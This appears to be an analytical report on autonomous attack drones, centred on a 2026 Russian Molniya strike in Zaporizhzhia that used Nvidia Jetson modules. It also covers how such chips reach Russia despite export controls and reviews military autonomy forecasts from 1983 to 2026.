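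Bondar's judgement deserves some weight because the same study is sceptical of other Russian systems. The maker of the Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, credits it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike thought a person had flown the final approach. Captured Orions, which are larger Russian drones, had worse computers than the V2U and no advanced hardware for onboard AI, although they could carry much bigger computers.

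### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers first built it in garages, reportedly for about $300 each. The mass-produced versions already have a simple homing system. An operator locks on to a target, and the software follows a contrasting, moving object without identifying it. According to Ukrainian officials, Russia has been testing Molniyas with a Jetson Orin on Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 kilometres from the front, since May 2026.

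On 6 July about six Molniyas flew towards the city. Operators had sent one to a petrol station, but it failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August The New York Times published an investigation of the strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its evidence.

The drones had cameras but no antennas, and Ukrainian air defences picked up no radio signals from the group. Because the Jetson was unencrypted, investigators could read its contents, which included terrain images the drone could use to stay on course and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. These included petrol-station equipment, according to Militarnyi. The investigators concluded that the drone was meant to fly to the station and find a target there by itself, most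 likely a propane tank.

The code is stronger evidence than anything published about the V2U because it shows what the developers wanted the computer to do, but it does not show what the computer did on 6 July. The investigators inferred from the software and the drone's course that its target was the propane tanks. Nobody has published a log showing that the drone had detected a tank before it hit the building, and it may still have been navigating.

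It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators recovered unencrypted modules both from the 6 July attack, which involved several drones, and from test drones that had stayed intact. Investigators examined the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but Meduza points out that this wreckage does not appear in the Times article. Reporters saw two other Molniyas and photographed the module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orins, but the only public evidence about the software comes from statements by Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them.

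Whether this was self-targeting depends partly on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the software chose only where to hit it, so the drone might be semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. If the target was a propane tank, the software chose it. The code supports the second reading, because a program that searches for a category of object will attack whichever one it finds. According to DroneXL, Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in simulation to hunt specific objects. The Molniya's task was harder than the one facing Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, because a propane tank does not transmit and the software had to recognise it in a camera image.

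Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with a system of this kind. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, makes the broader claim that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That is much harder to establish, because a V2U that killed soldiers months earlier might have left no usable evidence. Bondar's April study mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, though "casualties" can mean injuries.

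Militarnyi's late-November article adds no forensic evidence about the strike. But investigators have found Nvidia modules in several other Russian weapons, though usually with less evidence of whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

| Weapon | Nvidia module | Published evidence on target selection |
|---|---|---|
| ZALA 421-16E, a reconnaissance drone | Jetson TX2 | None |
| Shahed-136 variant found in June 2025 | Jetson Orin | Camera and video guidance, so an operator could have chosen |
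| V2U | Jetson Orin | Detector on board, no link in drones from October 2025 onwards |
| Molniya test version, 2026 | Jetson Orin | No antenna, code listing kinds of target |
| S-71M cruise missile, reported in August 2026 | Jetson Orin | None beyond the module itself |

### The reported Ukrainian test

Ukraine may have let drones choose human targets two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. According to a report published on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian forces flew ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and switched them to "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks.

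Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to one named source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. According to the article, confirmation is unlikely, but if the claim is true, it would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat.

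A drone developer may gain from a reputation for advanced technology, so the Chasiv Yar claim needs support from someone else. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza adds that no deaths from those attacks had been reported. These tests, in 2026, make the claim about 2024 somewhat more plausible but do not confirm it. The claim also includes no description of the computer or count of the hits, so even if it is true, it does little to show how much computing self-targeting requires.

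### Whether a better chip would have helped

The Molniya had to recognise one class of object in an area a person had assigned, and a Jetson Orin is fast enough for that. An Orin Nano takes 4.6 to 32.6 milliseconds to process an image with a YOLO26 detector. In that time, a drone flying at 30 metres a second, a plausible speed for a small fixed-wing aircraft, covers between 14 centimetres and 1 metre. A propane tank does not move, so a faster chip would have made no useful difference.

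Bondar emphasizes speed more, writing that low delay is decisive when milliseconds can determine whether a mission succeeds. That may be true of an interceptor chasing an agile missile, but it is hard to see how it applies to an attack on a petrol station.

The published accounts do not explain why the drone failed to get around the building. Slow computing is an unlikely cause. If the drone had to move 20 metres sideways and could accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², the manoeuvre would take 2 seconds, during which the drone would fly 60 metres. A computing delay of 50 milliseconds would add only 1.5 metres to that distance, and an apartment building is visible from much further away. The forest drone avoided trees at 20 metres a second with a $21 computer. The Molniya's software may not have treated the building as an obstacle or may have miscalculated the drone's position, or the airframe may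 have turned too slowly, and a faster chip would not by itself fix any of these problems.

The drone also didn't need a better chip to detect people. The standard versions of YOLOv5 and YOLO26 already do this, because "person" is one of the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, the dataset they are trained on. None of the published accounts suggests that the Molniya's software checked for people. A camera often can't show whether someone is a civilian or a soldier, but that mattered little here, because most people at a petrol station in a city are civilians. The danger to them came mainly from the decision to send the drone there.

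Russia made that decision many times, and presumably not only for drones with a Jetson. According to DroneXL, the city's acting mayor counted 54 drone strikes on petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July. Air-defence officials said the autonomous tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but they did not know why. Pumps and tanks look much the same at every station, which would make them convenient for testing a detector, but this does not explain the recruitment offices.

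A drone that navigated better might have killed more people, because it could have reached the propane tanks. Better hardware makes a weapon safer for civilians only if its developers use the extra capacity for that purpose.

The strike is also poor evidence that the drones are reliable. Ukrainian officials said that some of the AI-equipped drones in the attack failed to explode, and nobody has published how many of the Molniyas tested since May found a target by themselves. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them. If he is right, Russia was still testing the system in a city where its mistakes killed civilians.

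### Where the components come from

Ukraine's military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons, which listed more than 5,350 components in January 2026. Bondar picked out the 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors that came from drones and could support AI. Companies headquartered in the United States accounted for 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 percent of these 705 parts.

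Bondar counted every processor that could theoretically support AI, and many of these are probably far weaker than a Jetson, so the 57 percent figure does not mean that 57 percent of Russia's drones run on American AI computers. Swiss companies come second with over a fifth of the processors, most likely because STMicroelectronics, whose microcontrollers are common in drone autopilots, has its headquarters in Switzerland. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) found only nine Nvidia records among the database's 6,377 in November 2026, spread over seven types of weapon. A record does not show how many copies of a weapon contained the part.

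Knowing where a manufacturer is headquartered does little to identify who sold the part to Russia. Chinese companies make few of these components but pass on many of them. US officials have named China and Hong Kong as the main routes for restricted technology into Russia, and Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

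### How Nvidia's products get past export controls

On 5 December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported, based on customs records, that more than $108 million worth of Nvidia products had reached Russia since the full-scale invasion began in 2022. *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that over 300 intermediary companies shipped them from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and Finland. Most of the products were under US or EU sanctions at the time.

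*At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) reports that most of these companies exported Nvidia products to Russia only once. This makes enforcement difficult, because by the time officials identify a company from its customs records and sanction it, its only shipment has already arrived, and the buyer can use another company for the next one.

The $108 million covers Nvidia products of all kinds, so it does not show how many Jetsons reached Russia. The figure may also be too low. Bondar cites 2024 reporting that intermediaries in India, including pharmaceutical companies, had supplied servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other advanced computing parts. Part of the difference may be chips that customs officials recorded as another manufacturer's servers.

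Nvidia told the Times that it does not sell the modules in Russia. It acknowledged that other companies resell them widely and said it cannot track where each device goes afterwards. According to Jackson, Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia in March 2022. Markings on the Jetson in the S-71M missile show that the module was made in March 2025, so Russia is not just using up older stock. Jackson also writes that few people have publicly tried to trace how the particular modules in these weapons got to Russia, so the general routes are much better known than the route of any one module.

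The company's explanation is plausible for a product like this. A Jetson costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a pocket, and robot makers, universities and hobbyists all buy it. A data-centre server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and has far fewer buyers, so a manufacturer can check them more easily. Although tracking every module is difficult, Nvidia may still be able to act on large or unusual orders through its distributors. IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether the company was taking the necessary steps and called on its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about how it monitors where its products go.

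By the end of November 2026, US officials were considering tighter export rules for Jetson modules, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). Until then, the dispute over Nvidia's exports had centred on its most advanced data-centre chips. The officials had not decided which models the rules would cover, but the Jetson Nano and Orin were possibilities. Tighter rules could reduce the number of modules that resellers hold, but would do some harm to the civilian robot makers who buy most of the modules. The rules could do little about modules already in circulation.

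### Price and supply compared with speed

Nvidia's $249 Jetson Orin Nano kit would raise the price of a $300 Molniya drone to about $550, so the drone would have to hit roughly 1.8 times as many targets to be worth the extra money. A smuggled module probably costs more. The $249 kit would add only half a percent to the price of a Lancet, which costs about $50,000 by common estimates.

The total would still be small for the Russian state. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with some 400 Lancets. Putting an Orin Nano kit in each of those Molniyas would have cost about $550,000, the price of 11 Lancets. Price is a reason to leave the module out of a drone that does not need it, as the makers of Ukraine's much cheaper guidance modules do. But it would not stop Russia from equipping thousands of drones if self-targeting clearly worked better.

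Getting enough modules could be harder than paying for them. At 2,200 a month, Russia would need about 26,000 a year, worth $6.6 million at the retail price. Yle's total for all Nvidia products averages around $23 million a year, so the Molniyas alone would take more than a quarter of that. Russia might manage this by buying fewer of Nvidia's other products, but it would have to import many of one module through companies that mostly make a single shipment. There is no public count of the Jetsons Russia has obtained, and no direct evidence that a shortage has held it back.

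Unfinished software could explain the small numbers just as well. Russia started testing the Jetson version of the Molniya only in May 2026, and it had little reason to buy thousands of modules before it knew the system worked. Bondar's study found that the Russian state tends to pay for mass production only after a design has succeeded in combat, as the original Molniya had.

If supply becomes the limit, it will affect self-targeting more than terminal guidance. The standard Molniya's homing system follows a patch of contrast rather than a recognised object, so it needs far less computing, and a drone that cost $300 is very unlikely to have contained a Jetson. Russia could keep building those drones by the thousand without any Nvidia modules, as long as an operator chose each target.

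## Forecasts from 1983 to 2020 and what became of them

The Jetson Orin modules in Russia's test drones are much faster than the computer the Pentagon once thought an army vehicle would need in order to drive itself. Forecasts of military autonomy go back more than forty years, and some gave both a date and a computing requirement, so we can check whether slow computers caused the delays.

### DARPA's autonomous land vehicle

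In October 1983, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* announced a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on AI and the computers to run it. One of its three test projects was a vehicle that would drive itself at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads and across country. DARPA scaled up from laboratory experiments to estimate that the vehicle's vision software would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. The most powerful conventional computers of the time managed 30 to 40 million. The vehicle's computers also had to weigh no more than about 90 to 230 kilograms and draw less than a kilowatt. DARPA estimated that its long-range goals would require a trillion operations a second.

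DARPA had good reason to worry about speed. A university robot that steered itself down corridors needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved. It would have needed a computer about a thousand times as fast to keep up with a person walking.

The second project, the Pilot's Associate, was to monitor a fighter's systems and advise its pilot. It would store expert knowledge as thousands of rules, and DARPA wanted a computer that could process them perhaps 100 times as fast as existing technology and still fit in the aircraft.

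*Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) listed the vehicle's yearly targets. The results come mainly from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme that shares the plan's title.

| Year | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of road at up to 10 km/h | 1 km at an average of 3.5 km/h in May, up to 10 km/h by the end of the year |
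| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding small obstacles | A successful road demonstration in June, with the obstacle software still to be added |
| 1987 | 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h | A cross-country drive around gullies and bushes; on roads, up to 20 km/h, or 8 km/h around obstacles |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | DARPA cancelled the programme in April |
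| 1990 | 50 km of road at up to 50 km/h, and 20 km of woodland | None |

Slow computers held the vehicle back. In 1985 they took 1.75 seconds to find the road in one picture, and in that time the vehicle travelled almost 5 metres at 10 kilometres an hour. At the 1990 target speed it would have travelled 24 metres. Leighty and Lane described the vehicle's image processor as "almost compute bound" at 10 kilometres an hour, and the processor could not analyse the video and the laser scanner's data at the same time. The University of Maryland wrote a program that could follow curves on uneven ground, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

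Roland and Shiman also describe many problems that faster computers would not have solved. Shadows confused the vision software, as did the low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac and dirt that other vehicles had carried onto the road. Researchers found that no single program could follow every kind of road, and a Carnegie Mellon University team that built a smaller test vehicle was still reporting this in 1991. Time magazine reported both that the vision system would need about ten times the speed of the supercomputers of the time and that the vehicle mixed up shadows and logs.

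A German van showed that better software could drive a vehicle much faster with the computers of the time. In 1987, the year DARPA's vehicle reached 20 kilometres an hour, a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich reached 96 on an autobahn without traffic. It used Intel microprocessors that each ran less than a million instructions a second. Its software predicted where the edges of the lane would appear and examined only those parts of the picture, much as the MonoRace racing drone later did with gates. A lack of computing power therefore does not explain why DARPA's vehicle was so slow on paved roads. The van does not show that DARPA could have met all its targets, because an empty motorway is far easier to drive on than a desert.

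The way DARPA ran the programme made things worse. In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract to build the vehicle, months before most of the researchers who were to supply its vision software had contracts. DARPA then scheduled extra public demonstrations, and before one of them the engineers ran over 400 tests in two months, which left little time to try new software. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher who reviewed the project in 1987, called it "too much demo-driven". The Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white.

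Roland and Shiman mainly blame DARPA's failure to connect its research with its applications. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, Gwern suggests instead that many of the goals were premature. Later vehicles give some support to both views. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, described robotic vehicles that performed 20 billion calculations a second. They could drive at about 32 kilometres an hour on poorly defined dirt trails while avoiding obstacles, and at over 110 kilometres an hour on well-marked roads in good weather. DARPA's 1983 estimate of the computing needed was therefore about right for difficult ground, and computers that fast did not fit in a car until around 2000.

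In March 2004, the best vehicle in DARPA's desert race for driverless vehicles covered 12 of 229 kilometres. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 212-kilometre course. Processors improved only modestly in those 19 months, so most of the progress must have come from better software, sensors and testing. Hardware probably put the 1990 targets out of reach, but it wasn't the only obstacle, and it wasn't the reason the programme ended in 1988.

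The Pilot's Associate never entered service either, but according to Roland and Shiman, the programme's speech recognition met its numerical targets, partly because it ran on more powerful machines.

### One third of deep-strike aircraft by 2010

In October 2000, the US Congress set two goals in section 220 of the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001*. One third of the military's deep-strike aircraft were to be unmanned by 2010, and one third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. These were targets rather than predictions, and the law included no figures for computing. It specified "remotely controlled technology", so a drone flown entirely by a pilot on the ground would have counted.

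The military missed both goals almost completely. It had no unmanned deep-strike aircraft in service in 2010. In 2015 it had thousands of small robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, but no unmanned combat vehicles in regular service.

The aircraft goal was already unrealistic two years after Congress set it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002) gave the Pentagon until fiscal 2010 just to develop a combat drone and assess whether to put it into service. It predicted that the military would "probably" be operating F-16-sized unmanned aircraft by 2012, and that these would "possibly" carry out deep strikes. In 2006 the Pentagon ended the joint Air Force and Navy programme for such an aircraft. The Navy's successor, the X-47B, first flew in February 2011 and never became a combat aircraft.

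According to *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next Generation UAS Force* (2013), the Pentagon had concentrated its drone spending since 2001 on fairly cheap surveillance aircraft for fighting insurgents in places where they were unlikely to be shot down. These aircraft were useful in Iraq and Afghanistan, but they could not have got through the air defences that a deep-strike aircraft has to face.

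Reliability was a more obvious problem than computing. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported in 2002 that the Predator drone had 32 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.5 for the F-16 in a recent year. Across the three main types of drone, engines and power systems caused 37 percent of accidents. Flight controls caused another 26 percent, and some of those accidents may have involved computers. The law allowed remote control, so slow AI chips cannot explain why the military missed its goals.

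### The Pentagon's two curves

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) contains the closest thing to a test of the hardware view. It called increased onboard processing "the key enabler" of autonomy and charted autonomy and processor speed on facing pages.

The autonomy chart used a ten-level scale from the Air Force Research Laboratory. At level 1, a person guides the aircraft remotely. At level 4, the aircraft can replan its own route. At level 6, a group of aircraft can change tactics together, and at level 10, a swarm is fully autonomous. The Pentagon placed the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, between levels 2 and 3.

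| Forecast in 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Processors running at 1,000 GHz by 2013 | About 5 GHz in 2013 |
| Silicon transistors reach a physical limit of 0.1 micron in 2015–2020 | Chipmakers passed 0.1 micron by 2004 and kept going |
| Optical processors on the market by about 2005 and biochemical ones by 2015 | Nearly all processors are still silicon |
| The Air Force demonstrates level 6 by 2007 | Arguably met in 2005 |
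| The Navy demonstrates level 7 by 2008, the Air Force level 8 by 2013 | No clear public demonstration of either by those dates |
| 290 military drones by 2010 | Several thousand |

The 1,000 GHz forecast was about four times what the Pentagon's own assumption implied. Processors that ran at 1 GHz in 2001 and doubled in speed every 18 months would reach 256 GHz in 2013. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot, so chipmakers put more processors on each chip instead. A top graphics processor in 2013 performed over 4 trillion calculations a second, roughly a thousand times as many as an ordinary 1 GHz processor of 2001. The forecast was 200 times too high for clock speed but about right for computing power, at least for work that a chip can divide into parallel parts, such as running neural networks.

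Autonomy did not keep up with processing power. In its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, the Department of Defense wrote that its unmanned systems still involved "a high degree of human interaction". If processing had been the only thing missing, a thousandfold increase should have made these systems more autonomous than that.

Defenders of the hardware view could reply that the graphics processors of 2013 drew around 250 watts, too much for a small drone, and that military aircraft often keep old processors for years. But a Global Hawk has the wingspan of an airliner and could have carried a much better computer. The lack of suitable software is a more convincing explanation. Researchers only learned in about 2012 how to make neural networks that recognised objects well in ordinary photographs. They used graphics processors to do it, so hardware helped to make the software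 possible, but the military could not have bought that software in 2008 because it did not yet exist.

It is debatable whether level 6 was demonstrated. In February 2005, two X-45A combat drones determined between them which was better placed to attack a simulated target, while a person authorised the attack. That seems close to changing tactics as a group, but it was a demonstration by test aircraft, and the programme ended the following year.

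The Pentagon's decision to leave chip development to industry worked well. In 2001, the Office of the Secretary of Defense listed $1.24 billion in drone research and classed only about 1 percent of it as information processing, reasoning that commercial companies dominated the field. That share understates spending on autonomy, because the office listed at least $106 million for autonomy and autonomous control under aircraft platforms. Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon's contact for the 2002 roadmap, later told Defense Media Network that commercial processors had let the Pentagon put "significant autonomy" into drones at very reasonable cost.

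The 2001 forecast of 290 drones was far too low. By early 2012 the US military had about 7,500. Most were hand-launched Ravens, which the forecast did not cover, but the military also had more than 290 of the larger types.

Later Pentagon forecasts were inconsistent about how fast autonomy would come. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005) reported on a new roadmap in which unmanned aircraft would carry out airlift, long-range strikes and air-to-air combat within two decades. According to the magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), the Air Force was looking four decades ahead when it described drones that would fly as wingmen to crewed aircraft and use weapons autonomously. The first forecast was too early for the US Air Force, although Ukraine and Russia were using drones for long-range strikes by 2025. The second may prove too cautious, since prototype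 wingmen were already flying in 2026.

### The 2015 open letter

In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. They wrote that deploying such weapons would be practically, if not legally, feasible "within years, not decades". Their example was an armed quadcopter that could search for and kill people who met predefined criteria. Their definition of autonomous weapons excluded cruise missiles and drones for which humans make all targeting decisions.

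The letter gave no computing requirement, but it argued that these weapons would need no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials and would become cheap to mass-produce, which implies that ordinary chips would be enough. They were not quite enough when the letter appeared. The first YOLO detector, published a month earlier, processed 45 images a second but ran on a 250-watt graphics processor. Within ten years, a 25-watt Jetson module could do the same job more accurately.

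The forecast was right about feasibility. The Molniya drones that Russia tested in Zaporizhzhia in 2026, 11 years after the letter, probably meet its description of a weapon that selects its own target. If the unconfirmed report from Chasiv Yar is true, Ukrainian drones that selected their own targets killed soldiers nine years after the letter. "Years, not decades" is vague enough to cover either date, and it would have been hard to prove wrong before about 2035.

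Autonomous weapons became feasible roughly when the signatories expected. The signatories also expected them to become ubiquitous among major military powers, which had not happened by late 2026. Russia was still testing the Molniya's software, and Ukraine still officially required a person to approve attacks.

### The dogfight planned for July 2021

In June 2020, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said that the Air Force Research Laboratory aimed to have an autonomous aircraft fight a human pilot in July 2021, an idea he called bold. The Air Force published no estimate of the computing this would need.

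The software seemed nearly ready when an AI agent won the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials two months later. But the X-62A did not fight a real F-16 until September 2023, 26 months after the target date.

The fight seems to have been late largely because the jet was not ready. In June 2021, a month before the planned date, engineers were still fitting the X-62A with the systems that would let outside software fly it. AI agents first flew the jet in December 2022, 17 months after the planned fight, and a dogfight followed nine months later. The new equipment included a computer, so hardware did contribute to the delay. But the engineers' problem, much like the F-35's, was installing it safely in a fighter, and there is no sign that they were waiting for a faster chip.

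### Errors in both directions

Forecasters were too optimistic mainly about whole systems that someone had to build, test, fund and want. DARPA's vehicle, the unmanned strike fleet and the 2021 dogfight all depended on several organisations finishing their work on time. Some of these dates were also meant to pressure engineers. Roland and Shiman report that Clint Kelly, who ran DARPA's vehicle project, said he asked researchers for realistic milestones and then added about 20 percent. It would be unfair to judge such a target as his honest prediction.

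The forecasts were too pessimistic about progress that didn't require a decision to trust machines with more responsibility. The Pentagon underestimated how small transistors would get and how many drones it would buy. The Raven drone needed no new doctrine on the use of force, and soldiers could learn to fly it quickly.

The forecasts of computing alone were fairly accurate. DARPA's computing estimate for difficult ground was about right, and the Pentagon roughly predicted the growth in computing power but got the clock speed badly wrong. Neither forecast could show when the software would be ready. Someone in 1983 who knew exactly when a computer doing 20 billion calculations a second would fit in a car could have ruled out a self-driving desert vehicle before about 2000, but could not have known that the best one in 2004 would stop after 12 kilometres.

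These forecasts are also the ones people remember, so their average error is not a reliable estimate for forecasts in general. Missed goals with famous dates attract attention, while a forecaster who correctly predicted in 2001 that little would change probably didn't publish a roadmap.

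## Forecasts made since 2020 and how they stand

DARPA in 1983 and the Pentagon in 2001 estimated how much computing power autonomy would need. Few of the better-known forecasts since 2020 include such an estimate. The recent forecasts are also harder to score, because forecasters use "fully autonomous" to mean several different things.

### What "fully autonomous" can mean

In the loosest sense, "fully autonomous" includes terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units already used widely in 2025 to reach targets that a person had picked. In a stricter sense, it means that the weapon picks its own targets, usually inside an area that a person assigned. It can also mean that nobody pilots any part of the mission. Tomahawk cruise missiles met that definition in the 1980s, flying to targets that planners had chosen in advance.

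Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the definition. In June 2026, Ukraine put into wider production an interceptor drone that can attack Russian Shaheds. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions* reports that it automates 95 percent of the process. The operator still selects the Shahed and orders the strike, and the software does the rest. The basis for the 95 percent figure is unclear. The interceptor is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because the operator selects the target, which is the deciding factor in the directive's definition.

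A weapon would count as autonomous if it chose its targets and the operator could only stop it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* argues for using such supervised weapons against mass drone attacks, because waiting for a person to approve every interception could lead to deaths. It adds that full autonomy "remains rare".

Official positions don't make clear what Ukraine allows. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That can't be true of all its weapons, because *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, advertises a system that identifies, tracks and engages a drone by itself once the operator gives the order.

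A forecast also has to be judged by how widely it predicted a weapon would be used. A demonstration requires only one successful flight. In combat testing, an army uses the weapon against the enemy while its developers are still changing it. Mass deployment should mean at least that ordinary units use the weapon routinely and in the thousands.

### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to counter China's military build-up. Officials were still confident close to the deadline. In December 2024 a deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the programme, said it was "in good shape" to deliver the systems within eight months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. In June 2025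 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth testified that the programme had made "enormous strides", Responsible Statecraft reports.

By the deadline in August 2025, the military had received hundreds of Replicator drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) quotes T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase until that summer, as saying that thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reports that Allen considered the job done. His view is reasonable if the goal was to order the drones, but the Pentagon had promised to field them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified and that supporters credit Replicator with changing how the Pentagon buys weapons.

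If Allen's account is right, procurement and production caused the shortfall. None of these reports blames the drones' computers.

The autonomy of the delivered drones is harder to establish. The Pentagon kept the programme so secret that some members of Congress complained they could not get information about it. The Washington Times (2024) identifies two of the models as Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100, small commercial drones for Army companies. Replicator also selected the Switchblade 600, an attack drone whose operator picks the target. The "autonomous" systems the Pentagon promised were therefore evidently not required to choose their own targets, and even full delivery would have been weak evidence that drones could do so.

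Hegseth has since made a larger promise of tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the first phase was to buy 30,000 attack drones at $5,000 each, and the price is to fall to $2,300 as orders grow to 150,000. Nvidia's $249 Orin Nano kit would add 5 percent to the first price and 11 percent to the second. The Pentagon's price target could therefore make a capable computer harder to justify, even if the computer's price doesn't rise.

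### The uncrewed fighters

In April 2024 the US Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to develop its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It planned to decide on production in fiscal 2026 and to have the aircraft operational before the end of the decade.

It met the first date. U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* announced production contracts in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, and a plan to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Ryan's *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (2026) reports that by 31 July the first of Anduril's Ohio-built jets had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its own. Neither company's aircraft form operational squadrons yet, and Military Periscope's *Anduril’s FQ-44 Advances to Production*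 (2026) notes that the initial group of Anduril aircraft is for more testing and evaluation.

*Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) describes two delays, both caused by software. An error in an autopilot program stopped flight tests for a little over a month. Anduril's first flight, in late October 2025, came months late because the company wanted the jet to fly with semi-autonomous software from the start. Both delays were short for a combat aircraft, and neither company was waiting for a faster chip. This fits Steckler's expectation that computing would soon stop being a problem on large aircraft.

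The Air Force has not yet decided whose software will fly the missions. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after it ordered the aircraft. It put six companies in a pool of suppliers and paid three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, to compete in the first of two six-month rounds. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives pilots a combat capability they find useful, which suggests it is not yet sure of the software.

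The Air Force calls the jets "semi-autonomous", so it could meet its end-of-decade deadline without fielding an aircraft that picks its own targets.

### Six months to drones without pilots

Robert Brovdi, who commands the Ukrainian drone unit Madyar's Birds, said that Ukrainian drones could be flying without human pilots in as little as six months. The drones would decide where to fly and how to hit their targets, and would distinguish friend from foe. The Decoder reported his forecast in *Ukrainian drones could fly autonomously within six months, says drone unit commander*, which appears to date from autumn 2024.

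The six months in Brovdi's forecast ended in spring 2025, and drones that pick their own targets were not in general use. In October 2025, according to Bondar, the problem of distinguishing friend from foe was still unsolved. If the unconfirmed report from Chasiv Yar is true, a few Ukrainian drones had already picked their own targets before Brovdi made his forecast, so the hard part was making them dependable enough for ordinary units.

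Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the Ukrainian drone-software company Twist Robotics, says that AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest had fallen sharply by June. He told Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without any training. By his account, units set them up badly, the guidance failed, and soldiers stopped wanting it. Sakharchuk has a commercial reason to blame cheap rivals, but others describe similar disappointment. In the same article, the drone commander Heorhii Volkov said that trees confused the software and that it mistook shiny puddles for vehicles. A larger network on a better chip might make fewer such recognition errors, but units would still have needed training to set up the kits.

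### Two sceptical forecasts from 2025

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, called promises of an immediate revolution in AI drones "premature" in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The institute argued that narrow, pre-trained functions such as locking on to a target need little processing power, but that the ability to select targets and adapt to events takes "significant computing power, a large data cloud", new algorithms and long testing.

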